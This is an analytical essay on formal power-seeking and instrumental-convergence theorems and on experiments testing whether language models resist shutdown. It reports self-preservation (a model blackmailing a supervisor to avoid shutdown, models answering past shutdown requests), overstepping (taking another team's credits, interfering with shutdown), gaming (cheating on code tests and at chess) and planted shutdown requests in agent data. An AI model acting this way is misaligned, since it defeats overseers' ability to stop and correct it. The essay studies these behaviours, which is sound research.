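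### Retargeting actions and retargeting outcomes

Suppose that at the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can go down or take one of four other actions, all of which are fatal. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward takes a fatal action for at least four-fifths of the goals in any orbit with five different values, so it usually dies. An agent that picks the final screen with the highest value usually goes down. If each fatal action leads to one final screen and going down can lead to 1,000, at least 250 times as many goals favor going down as favor the fatal actions.

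Both agents are retargetable, but changing the first agent's goal changes which actions it takes, while changing the second agent's goal changes which final results it reaches. Only the second kind gives an agent a tendency to survive, because staying alive makes more results reachable but doesn't add any actions at the start. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning and less useful. People usually want a machine to produce a result, such as a clean room, and leave the individual movements to it.

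### Capability and retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. A method is useful if it can train an agent for many different tasks, which means changing the reward changes what the agent brings about. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, nearly any method can train an agent to stay at the start if only the starting state earns a reward. If only the end of the game earns a reward, most methods available in 2022 would fail, but a sufficiently good one would succeed. They argue that because the reinforcement-learning agents of that time couldn't learn complicated ways of avoiding shutdown, those agents weren't dangerous. They predict that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that tend to seek power.

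The argument is convincing about the ability to explore. As DQN shows, designers can't redirect a method towards outcomes its agents never find, so redirecting it requires some capability. Capability isn't enough, though, because an agent may be able to reach an outcome and still never choose it under any setting its designers use.

The prediction also depends on what the parameter θ represents. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting agent. A commenter, Elstner, also noted that θ belongs to the training procedure, and accepted that the theorem is therefore weaker than a proof that a particular agent will probably seek power. The theorem describes the collection of agents that training would produce across all the permuted reward functions.

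Designers won't do that. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls ignoring designers' actual choices in this way "designer neutrality". Retargetability does matter for designers' mistakes, because a procedure that responds strongly to its reward function will also respond strongly to errors in it.

Turner and Tadepalli state several limits of their results. The results don't prove that anyone will build a misaligned agent that seeks power, and they don't apply to procedures that aren't retargetable. Some power-seeking is also harmless. For example, people might want a map-making robot to avoid being deactivated. Theorem 3.6 doesn't assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply it to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. They also expect, without proof, that a procedure that gradually approaches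 a retargetable one will show the same tendencies after a finite time. Even the semi-formal analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* took several pages of proofs, and real environments are much more complicated.

### Systems that refuse some outcomes

Designers could also try to make a system that refuses certain outcomes whatever its goal. Whether it is still retargetable depends on which sets of outcomes we compare. Suppose the system can bring about ten outcomes: being off, two ordinary jobs, and seven that require it to seize power. It never picks any of those seven, and picks whichever of the other three ranks highest under its goal.

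First let A be the three permitted outcomes and B the seven that require seizing power. The machine favors A under every goal, and permuting the goal doesn't change that, so the machine isn't retargetable from A to B. Theorem 3.6 therefore doesn't apply, even though B has more than twice as many outcomes as A.

Now let A be the off state alone and B the two jobs. If a goal makes the machine switch off, swapping the off state's value with that of either job makes it do that job instead. The machine is retargetable with n = 2, so at least twice as many goals make it stay on as make it switch off. A machine that refuses to seize power therefore still tends to avoid shutdown by permitted means, unless its designers rule those out too.

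How designers build the refusal also matters. If they only give the seven outcomes very low values, those values are part of the goal, and permutations can move them to the off state and the jobs. The theorem for rules based on expected utility then applies, and many of the goals it covers penalize the off state and the jobs instead of the seven outcomes. To avoid this, designers could restrict the allowed goals to those that penalize all seven outcomes heavily. The permutations that would redirect the machine towards seizing power then produce goals outside the allowed set, so condition 2 fails.

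Thorstad gives an example of a system that seems to refuse in this way. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It said it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. If θ is the aim that a user types in, this suggests that some changes to θ won't redirect the model towards some outcomes. But a single answer about an imaginary situation is weak evidence of what a system would do.

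If θ is instead the reward function used in training, the same model may be highly retargetable, since different rewards could have trained it to comply. A refusal can therefore protect against a user who types in a bad goal without protecting against a mistake in the training that produced the refusal.

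## Trained agents and the goals they learn

Designers use a reward function to adjust an agent during training, but the trained agent need not have that function as its goal. Suppose a robot earns reward each time it puts trash in a can. It might come to value clean floors, full cans, its owner's praise or the reward itself. Each of these goals could produce the same behavior during training but very different behavior afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this point about AI systems in general. To apply the theorems to a trained agent, we therefore need some account of which goals training produces.

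### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that trained agents will probably not make reward their main goal. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a robot is trained this way, and someone presses a reward button whenever it puts trash away. Each press strengthens the computations the network was running at the time, which probably had to do with trash, cans and arm movements. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to press it, because training has not strengthened any computation about the button.

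Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favors agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mainly care about other things. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but only under conditions that real agents don't meet. One condition is that the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did this even once would soon destroy itself.

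Turner's argument also uses a form of instrumental convergence. A robot that cares about trash would foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, so it would avoid the button to keep its present goal.

If this is right, a theorem about policies that are optimal for most reward functions doesn't describe what training on most reward functions would produce. A critic had objected to Turner that optimal policies have little to do with real agents, since the optimal policy for a human would include knowing an arbitrarily large amount at birth. Turner first defended optimal policies as a useful simplification, but later said that the critic had been right. Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about the utility function that an agent might use internally when it plans.

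On this reading, the outcomes to permute are the ones the agent itself distinguishes. An agent that regards all of Dreamland's sheep-counting as the same would have one outcome there instead of 20. But this reading assumes that the agent plans with something like a utility function, and Turner doubts that trained networks generally do.

There are good reasons to think that some systems could learn reward as a goal. Critics note that Turner's argument doesn't cover planning systems such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Language models are another difficult case. They learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already contain computations about reward that this training can strengthen. The 2022 essay did not analyze this case, and Turner has since said that it makes reward-seeking more likely than the essay suggested.

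Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seekers by definition, but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. Järviniemi cites Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model that cheated on the automatic tests used to check its code. Turner distinguishes such cheating from valuing reward for its own sake. A model may look for an unintended way to pass a test without valuing the reward it receives. The distinction is sound, but the two motives can lead to the same behavior, so we can't tell from a record of cheating which one a model has.

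### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a result that doesn't require the agent's goal to be the training reward. They assume that the agent learns some reward function from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which its behavior in training was optimal. Optimal here means that in every state the agent visited during training, the action it takes has the highest expected reward under that function.

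In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior was compatible with either of two goals, reaching the coin or reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played competently, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end, which was not the goal they had intended.

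Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never visited during training. One action there always leads to a shutdown state, also new to the agent, and the others lead elsewhere. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the earlier examples Off gave its reward at every step. Some of the other states are *recurrent*, meaning that some policy is certain to bring the agent back to them.

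A recurrent state's worth depends on V, the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. If the agent can reach the state in one step and stay there, V = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. If the state is ten steps away and the agent can return to it only every ten steps, V = γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰), which is 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 9.55 at γ = 0.99. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1 for any recurrent state the agent can reach.

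Suppose a training-compatible goal assigns a reward of 8 to shutdown and 0.5 to a Store where the agent can stay, with γ = 0.9. We can swap the two rewards and compare the totals, leaving out a factor of γ that both options share.

| | Value of shutting down | Value of staying in the Store |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 8 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Goal after the exchange | 0.5 | 8 × 10 = 80 |

The exchange works for any recurrent state with V greater than 1. Let *a* be the reward for shutdown and *b* the reward for the recurrent state. If shutting down is optimal, *a* must be at least *bV*, so *a* is greater than *b*. After the exchange, the recurrent state is worth at least *aV* and shutdown only *b*. Since *aV* > *a* > *b*, shutting down is no longer optimal. Rewards can't be negative in this model, so nothing the agent passes through on the way can lower its total. (The argument has to leave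 out goals that give zero to shutdown and to everything else within reach, because the agent then has nothing to choose between.)

The new goal is also training-compatible, because the exchange affects only states that the agent never visited in training. If there are n suitable recurrent states, exchanging rewards with each of them turns every goal that favors shutdown into n goals that avoid it. No two exchanges produce the same goal, because the large reward that used to belong to shutdown shows which state took part. By Theorem 3.6, each orbit therefore contains at least n times as many compatible goals that avoid shutdown as favor it, so the share that avoid it is at least

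n/(n + 1).

With nine such states, at least 90 percent of the compatible goals that favor one side or the other lead the agent to avoid shutdown, and with 99 states the share is at least 99 percent.

These are minimum shares, and the true share can be far higher. Suppose that the agent can reach nine rooms in one step and stay in any of them, that γ = 0.9, and that each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the agent collects the shutdown reward once, shutdown is best only if that reward is at least ten times each room's reward, which has a one in ten billion chance. If the agent collected the shutdown reward at every step, the chance that shutdown is best would be one in ten. Nearly all of the difference comes from the modeling choice to count the shutdown reward once rather than at every step.

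### Six assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for research into how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, with every member equally likely.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

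A network could satisfy the assumption that it has learned a goal without containing an explicit list of rewards, since it only has to act as if it maximized some reward function. But it also has to act that way in the new situation, and an agent that relies on habits suited to its training may not.

The theorem requires a finite environment and states that recur. The first requirement seems mild, since any real computer has finite memory. The second fails if a language model's state is all the text so far, because the text only gets longer. In that case, n is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Krakovna has said that the result was meant for standard reinforcement learning, not for language models.

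The discount rate γ only has to be high enough for V to exceed 1, which for the state ten steps away means above about 0.93. An agent that looks more than a few steps ahead could satisfy this. Ruling out negative rewards matters more, because an agent that expects only losses does best by stopping early.

Most machines in ordinary use can reach states from their training, so the assumption that no training state is reachable does not hold for them. A robot that enters an unfamiliar room can usually go back to a familiar one, and a coding assistant on a new project uses tools it has used before. CoinRun fits the assumption because designers swapped one set of levels for another, and the agent could not move between them.

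The proof also needs separation in the other direction, meaning that the agent couldn't have reached the new places from the ones it visited in training. Suppose a robot always stayed in its Workshop during training, collecting a reward of 1 per step, although it could have gone through a one-way door to the Store. If the Store is worth 0.5 per step and shutdown is worth 8, staying in the Workshop was optimal, so this goal is compatible with the robot's training. Exchanging those two values makes the Store worth 8 per step, and the robot should have gone there at once. The new goal is therefore incompatible with what the robot did in training, and the proof can't count it. An agent's behavior in training can be evidence about the value of places it never visited, if it could have gone there and didn't.

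The most doubtful assumption is that every compatible goal is equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that it treats training as having no influence on what an agent does in new states. In his example, someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake. He argues that present AI systems also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases, so they could likewise learn that they should honor requests to shut down. He adds that if there are infinitely many compatible goals, "equally likely" needs a more exact definition, which Krakovna and Kramar don't settle on.

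Experiments with small agents support part of this objection. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent went to the end of the level, which had always gone together with reward, rather than pursuing an arbitrary compatible goal. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the agent tended to head for that corner, and sometimes for the cheese. Turner points out that a goal picked uniformly from the compatible set would hardly ever produce this behavior, since most such goals favor some arbitrary square.

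But both agents also learned something their designers hadn't intended. Thorstad is right that training influences behavior in new situations, but the influence may not be the one designers want. An agent might learn to honor shutdown requests, or it might learn to finish tasks if nearly every training episode rewarded finishing them.

Krakovna replied to Turner that the compatible set needn't predict exactly how an agent will generalize, because power-seeking would be useful for most motives that training might produce. That may be true, but it is a claim about which motives training is likely to produce, and the count of n/(n + 1) doesn't support it. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general point that counting arguments are invalid unless they account for which solutions neural networks tend to learn.

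The theorem can still give a guarantee when goals are not equally likely. If each goal produced by an exchange is at least *c* times as likely as the original, the probability of avoiding shutdown is at least *cn*/(1 + *cn*), where *n* is the number of recurrent states. With *c* = 1/20, this bound is only 31 percent for nine recurrent states but 98 percent for 1,000. Nobody has measured *c* for a real training method.

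### Reinforcement-learning agents in small worlds

The clearest evidence about trained agents comes from gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. Thorstad discusses one that Cullen and colleagues used in 2026, where the agent is rewarded only for collecting coins and can make the game last longer by moving onto a button. In his example, there are two coins, the game lasts two steps, and the button adds three more. Standard reinforcement-learning agents often learn to press the button because the extra time lets them collect both coins, so prolonging the game is an instrumental goal.

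Cullen and colleagues then trained agents with a different reward, designed to make them indifferent to the length of the game. They measured this neutrality with the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible length. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer game 90 percent of the time scores 0.47. They also compared the number of coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

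Training an agent to collect coins therefore does not inevitably lead it to prolong the game. Thorstad objects that an agent indifferent to the game's length collects fewer coins than it could. If a short game allows one coin and a long one allows 100, an agent that chooses each half the time collects about 50 on average, when it could collect 100 by always choosing the long game.

### Language models told to stop

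Experiments on larger systems mostly use language models, which first learn to predict text and then receive further training, including reinforcement learning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that researchers often treat refusing or sabotaging shutdown as a proxy for power-seeking. Thorstad describes a well-known 2025 test by the AI company Anthropic, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. The scenario was invented and dramatic, so the model may have been playing a part or recognized that it was being tested.

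Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) used a simpler task in what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. They gave 13 models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

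These models had instructions to finish the problems and no instruction to accept shutdown. The rates changed greatly when the experimenters added one:

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | not given | not given | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | not given | not given | 2% |

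Thorstad also reports a follow-up in which Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind tested three leading models. Resistance to shutdown disappeared when the strengthened instruction also explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more on learning this. The result fits better with models that were unsure which instruction mattered more.

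In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this uncertainty by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and having seven models continue from that point. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They tested each model on 50 tasks from each source, with six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their trusted operator.

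The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller version that left out the signature check, the named operator and the reminder that checking was possible. In a third experiment, they planted unauthorized requests in data that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, and stopping was the wrong response.

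| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without check | Stopped for planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

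Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't verify, but complied with every request it could verify. Much of the apparent resistance in such a test may be ordinary caution about who is giving orders. The same caution protected Fable 5 and Qwen from the planted requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of them.

On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the request and received confirmation that it was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In 26 percent of the SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Another 19 percent were less serious because the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. In 14 percent of the SWE-bench failures, the stated reason was that the work was nearly finished. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request and then asked to postpone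 the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it.

Requests saying that the team had canceled the task met the least resistance from all three sources. We would expect this if models keep going in order to finish, because a canceled task leaves nothing to finish. But these requests also differed from the others in wording, which may explain some of the difference. The models' stated reasons are also uncertain evidence of their motives. Another AI model sorted those reasons into categories, and about half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no stated reason.

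### Taking shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested resource-seeking as well as self-preservation. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to exceed its budget, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. In another, the model had to finish its analyses before the machine it was using went out of service, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown.

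Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 percent.

Blocking the official procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut could complete the task, had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points (33 more cases in 210 runs). Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes AI agents that occasionally cheated at chess against a very strong program, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. In both studies, models broke rules more often when the rules kept them from the result they had been asked for.

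Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the behavior was rare and need not involve any plan against human interests. They also cite Hopman and colleagues, who found that scheming was rare in realistic situations but highly sensitive to prompt phrases that encouraged the model to act independently.

### Does more reinforcement learning matter?

If reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue results, more of it might make them more likely to resist shutdown. None of these studies of language models compares versions of one model that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they received. Comparing released models is a poor substitute, because they also differ in size, data and safety training. Those comparisons also give inconsistent results. In the math experiment the three most capable models resisted most, while in *ShutdownMod* GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 resisted least and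 the much smaller Qwen resisted most on two of the three sources.

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, presents a simple mathematical model in which training on a wider variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit that works for one task is strengthened only by that task, but thinking about how to get reward can help with all of them. With enough variety, such thinking can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. This is a hypothesis about how training works, and it still needs to be tested on real models.

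### From tested models to most goals

The rate of resistance in these experiments could not confirm or refute a claim about most goals, because the experimenters tested only a few models that companies had trained to be helpful, and gave them ordinary work to finish. In the theorems, every permuted version of a goal counts equally. A direct test would keep the environment fixed, train an agent on each permuted version of a reward function, including those that favor being off, and count how many of the agents avoid shutdown. Researchers could do this in a gridworld. The interesting cases would be agents that learn imperfectly, since the theorems already give the answer for agents that learn optimal policies, where the theorems' conditions hold.

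The experiments are more informative about which goals real training tends to produce, a question the theorems leave out. The near-zero rates for some models show that developers can train capable systems to stop when a trusted operator asks, at least during ordinary software work. Some models carried on after confirming a request to stop, so developers don't always succeed. Both results bear on Thorstad's complaint that counting permuted goals ignores how agents get their values.

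Biyani and colleagues tested only models pursuing tasks given in the conversation, and they note that a model pursuing a misaligned goal acquired in training might resist more. They also tested only how models respond once a request arrives, so a model that manipulated its operator into never making the request would have counted as fully compliant.

Passing a test rules out any goal that would have made the model fail it. But tests can't distinguish between goals that lead to different behavior only in situations nobody has tried. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have passed any number of tests in which the coin was at the end of the level.

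## Expected-utility agents whose desires are drawn at random

Most of the theorems for Markov decision processes treat a goal as a reward for each state, which the agent adds up over time. Some goals don't fit this form. For example, a person who wants to finish a novel before dying doesn't achieve a little of that goal at every step. Decision theory can represent such goals because it assigns a single value to each complete outcome. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow uses decision theory to ask what we could predict about a superintelligent agent called Sia if we knew nothing about her desires.

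Gallow finds that Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward acts that give her more choices later. Only the second is on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, and Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false.

### Drawing Sia's desires

In Gallow's model, a *world* is one complete way things could turn out. There are finitely many worlds, and Sia's desires give each one a number, its value. She always picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the worlds' values weighted by how likely the act makes each world. Her desires count as "sampled randomly" if they meet three conditions. Every world has the same expected value, μ. A world's value is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it. And the value of one world gives no information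 about the value of any other. For some results, Gallow also assumes that the values all come from the same normal distribution, a bell curve.

Gallow calls an act convergent if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from a menu of n acts. This is what "better than even odds" means in the paper. The threshold is low, since an 11 percent chance is enough when there are ten acts.

The results depend heavily on how detailed the worlds are. Two different acts can lead to the same world in a "small world" decision but not in a "grand world" decision, where each world includes a record of what Sia did, which she may also care about. Gallow mostly uses grand worlds, arguing that real agents face them. For example, if Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she may mind stopping to turn humanity's atoms into something else. Some people reply that a superintelligence would give up little by acquiring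 resources, but this already assumes something about Sia's desires, because how much she gives up depends on what she wants.

### One choice at a time

If Sia chooses once and her desires are sampled randomly, she is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. This is because every set of desires that favors A has an equally likely mirror image that favors B, in which a world worth 3 above μ is instead worth 3 below it. For example, suppose μ is 0, A leads to a world worth 4, and B gives equal chances of worlds worth 1 and 3. Then A is worth 4 and B is worth 2, so Sia prefers A. In the mirror image, A is worth −4 and B is worth −2, so she prefers B.

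This limits how large any bias can be. A must beat B to be the best available act, so no act can be best more than half the time. Gallow also proves that, for grand worlds, each of n acts is best with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four.

Between these limits, acts with more predictable results are more often the best available, and also more often the worst. An act certain to lead to one world has that world's value, which may be very high or very low, while an act that could lead to many worlds has an average of their values, which tends to stay near μ. Gallow measures predictability by squaring the probability of each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin flip between two worlds and 0.1 for an even spread over 100.

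Suppose act A has a certain outcome and acts B and C are equally uncertain. With normally distributed desires, the chances of each being best are:

| What B and C each lead to | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain world | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two equally likely worlds | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| 100 equally likely worlds | 48% | 26% | 26% |

This bias depends on the symmetry of the distribution. Suppose that each world independently has a 10 percent chance of being worth 1 to Sia and is otherwise worth 0, so that she values only a few worlds. She is then biased towards leaving more to chance. She prefers a coin flip between two worlds to a certain third world about 17 percent of the time, prefers the certain world about 10 percent of the time, and is indifferent otherwise.

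Even where the bias holds, it doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow points out that Sia can't easily predict what she will do once she is more intelligent, so enhancing her own cognition seems to leave more to chance. Staying alive might also leave more to chance if she is a very disruptive agent.

### Several choices in a row

Gallow considers two ways Sia might make a series of choices. A *resolute* agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best when she gets there. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will want to do at each later stage and chooses her first step accordingly. An agent who can bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did when his crew tied him to the mast, behaves like a resolute one.

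In Gallow's game "Take or Wait?", Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. Suppose there are five prizes and she has to take the last if she has refused the others. This gives her five plans, one for each prize. If her desires are sampled normally, each plan has a one-in-five chance of being best, and four of the five begin with waiting. A resolute Sia therefore has an 80 percent chance of waiting on the first day. So does a sophisticated Sia, because she compares the first prize with the best of the other four. This is the bias towards having more choices later. It is consistent with the result about pairs of acts, since taking the first prize still has an even chance of beating any one of the other plans.

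The bias towards keeping her desires works the same way. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about the prize, she has a reason to keep her desires if they favor *b*, as half of her possible desires do, and is indifferent if they favor *a*, since she gets *a* either way. In the grand-world version, she may also care whether her desires change. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two others. If the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Other arguments about preserving goals don't rely on random desires.

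The biases towards predictability and towards more choices can conflict. Suppose Sia can go left and choose between two certain prizes, or go right and choose among three lottery tickets. If each ticket guaranteed a single prize, she would go left with probability 40 percent. If each ticket instead has its own set of 100 equally likely prizes, that probability rises to about 71 percent.

Getting rid of humanity could involve the same conflict. It might let Sia make more choices, but the plan would depend on how people fought back, which is hard to predict. Gallow adds that a future without people might even contain fewer choices, because other agents often force us to make decisions.

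### Why survival gets no general bias

The third bias does not always favor survival, even though staying alive usually gives an agent more choices. Gallow's counterexample is Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one of her plans begins with the safe option, and the rest begin by playing. If the game offers at most two rounds and her desires are sampled normally, she plays the first round about 64 percent of the time. Offering more rounds can only raise this figure. Gallow finds that a sophisticated Sia is also more likely to play than not, though less likely to play than a resolute one.

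The example shows that having more choices later is different from being more likely to survive, but it does so by giving Sia nothing to choose after the safe option. A real agent that declined to play could still choose among many plans afterwards. If Sia instead chose between switching off for good and staying on to pick one of nine certain outcomes, she would stay on 90 percent of the time by the same method. Tarsney similarly counts survival as a form of power because a surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing.

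Gallow concludes that for most of the goals on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a randomly drawn Sia is no more likely to pursue the goal than not. This is true, but Bostrom claimed only that the goals are useful in a wide range of situations. To show that the thesis is mostly false, we would need to know how common each kind of decision is. Gallow says there is no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. That is as much a problem for refuting the thesis as for proving it.

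### A better position for later

Gallow posted a draft of the paper on an online forum, where a commenter objected that none of its models contained anything like the actions Bostrom had in mind. Instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later. An agent that chooses only once has no later choices to prepare for, so the results about single choices would be irrelevant.

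Gallow answered that those results were a starting point, meant to hold for every decision rather than for one model, and that they extend to sequences because a resolute agent makes a single choice among plans. The commenter replied that this extension changes the question. Suppose one plan consists of a million small changes to the world, and another begins by improving Sia's technology and continues with 999,999 larger changes. A Sia with random desires is equally likely to prefer either plan. But nearly all the plans that turn out to be best could still begin by improving technology, as the thesis predicts.

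A small example shows how both can be right. Sia will paint a two-panel sign using a machine with red, blue and yellow buttons. She gets two presses, and she can upgrade the machine first. Without the upgrade, the second press paints both panels, so she can make only three signs. With it, each press paints one panel, so she can make nine, including those three. She has nine possible sequences of presses either way.

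| What Sia's desires are about | Upgrading is better | No difference | Not upgrading is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished sign | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The whole record of what she did | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first row is a small-world decision and the second is a grand-world decision. The upgrade loses its advantage in the second row, just as staying on lost its advantage when goals were defined over complete records of actions.

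The commenter proposed a model in which an agent repeatedly edits a long list of numbers that describe the world. Gallow wasn't confident about what Sia would do in this model. More of her plans would begin by gaining power, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and it was hard to say which effect would be larger. The commenter then suggested making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions constant, so that neither bias would apply. The sign example has both features, and the upgrade is still favored there if Sia cares only about the sign.

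Other commenters objected that similar worlds should have similar values, which conflicts with the assumption that each value is independent. Gallow replied that the paper used the most natural distribution available, and asked critics who preferred another to specify it. That request is fair because the thesis needs some distribution, but independence is a strong assumption in grand-world decisions, where two worlds may differ only in one trivial act that a typical agent is unlikely to care about.

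### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom assumes that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes their goals, so he concludes that almost every superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that whether this argument works depends on what "promote" means, and that neither of the two main accounts in philosophy supports it.

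On the first account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would be under some baseline. Two possible baselines both face counterexamples. The first is the agent doing nothing. If a job applicant called Artie will get the job only by doing nothing, doing nothing can't raise his chances above that baseline, even though it gets him the job. The second is the agent not doing the action in question. Suppose Artie will get the job by writing to either the chair or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees him the job, but doesn't make it more likely, because he would have got it anyway.

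Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs. Writing to the chair *rather than* to the college president, who would reject him, promotes Artie's goal. Writing to the chair rather than the dean doesn't. The claim about resources then needs a second option too, and Sharadin argues that no choice of option makes it both true and dangerous:

- Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* promotes almost any goal. But this is dangerous only if an agent has no option in between.
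- Acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be a dangerous thing for every agent to have reason to do. But many goals give no such reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

On the second account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal more closely. If the goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach, counting another grain promotes it. Acquiring a fleet of trucks doesn't promote it, even if the trucks would help later, because no more grains have been counted. So acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal only if having them is part of the goal.

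We can test both accounts on a machine that has until the end of the year to calculate a very large number of digits of π. Suppose its chances are as follows:

| What the machine does | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| Uses the computers it has | 10% |
| Rents a few more | 90% |
| Tries to take over a data center | 79% |

The last figure assumes that the takeover has an 80 percent chance of working, that the machine then has a 99 percent chance of finishing, and that people switch it off if the takeover fails. Taking over the data center promotes the goal compared with acquiring nothing, but not compared with renting. This illustrates Sharadin's reply about open-ended goals such as calculating digits of π. Even if having extreme resources would help, *trying* to get them can be harder and riskier than trying to get a moderate amount.

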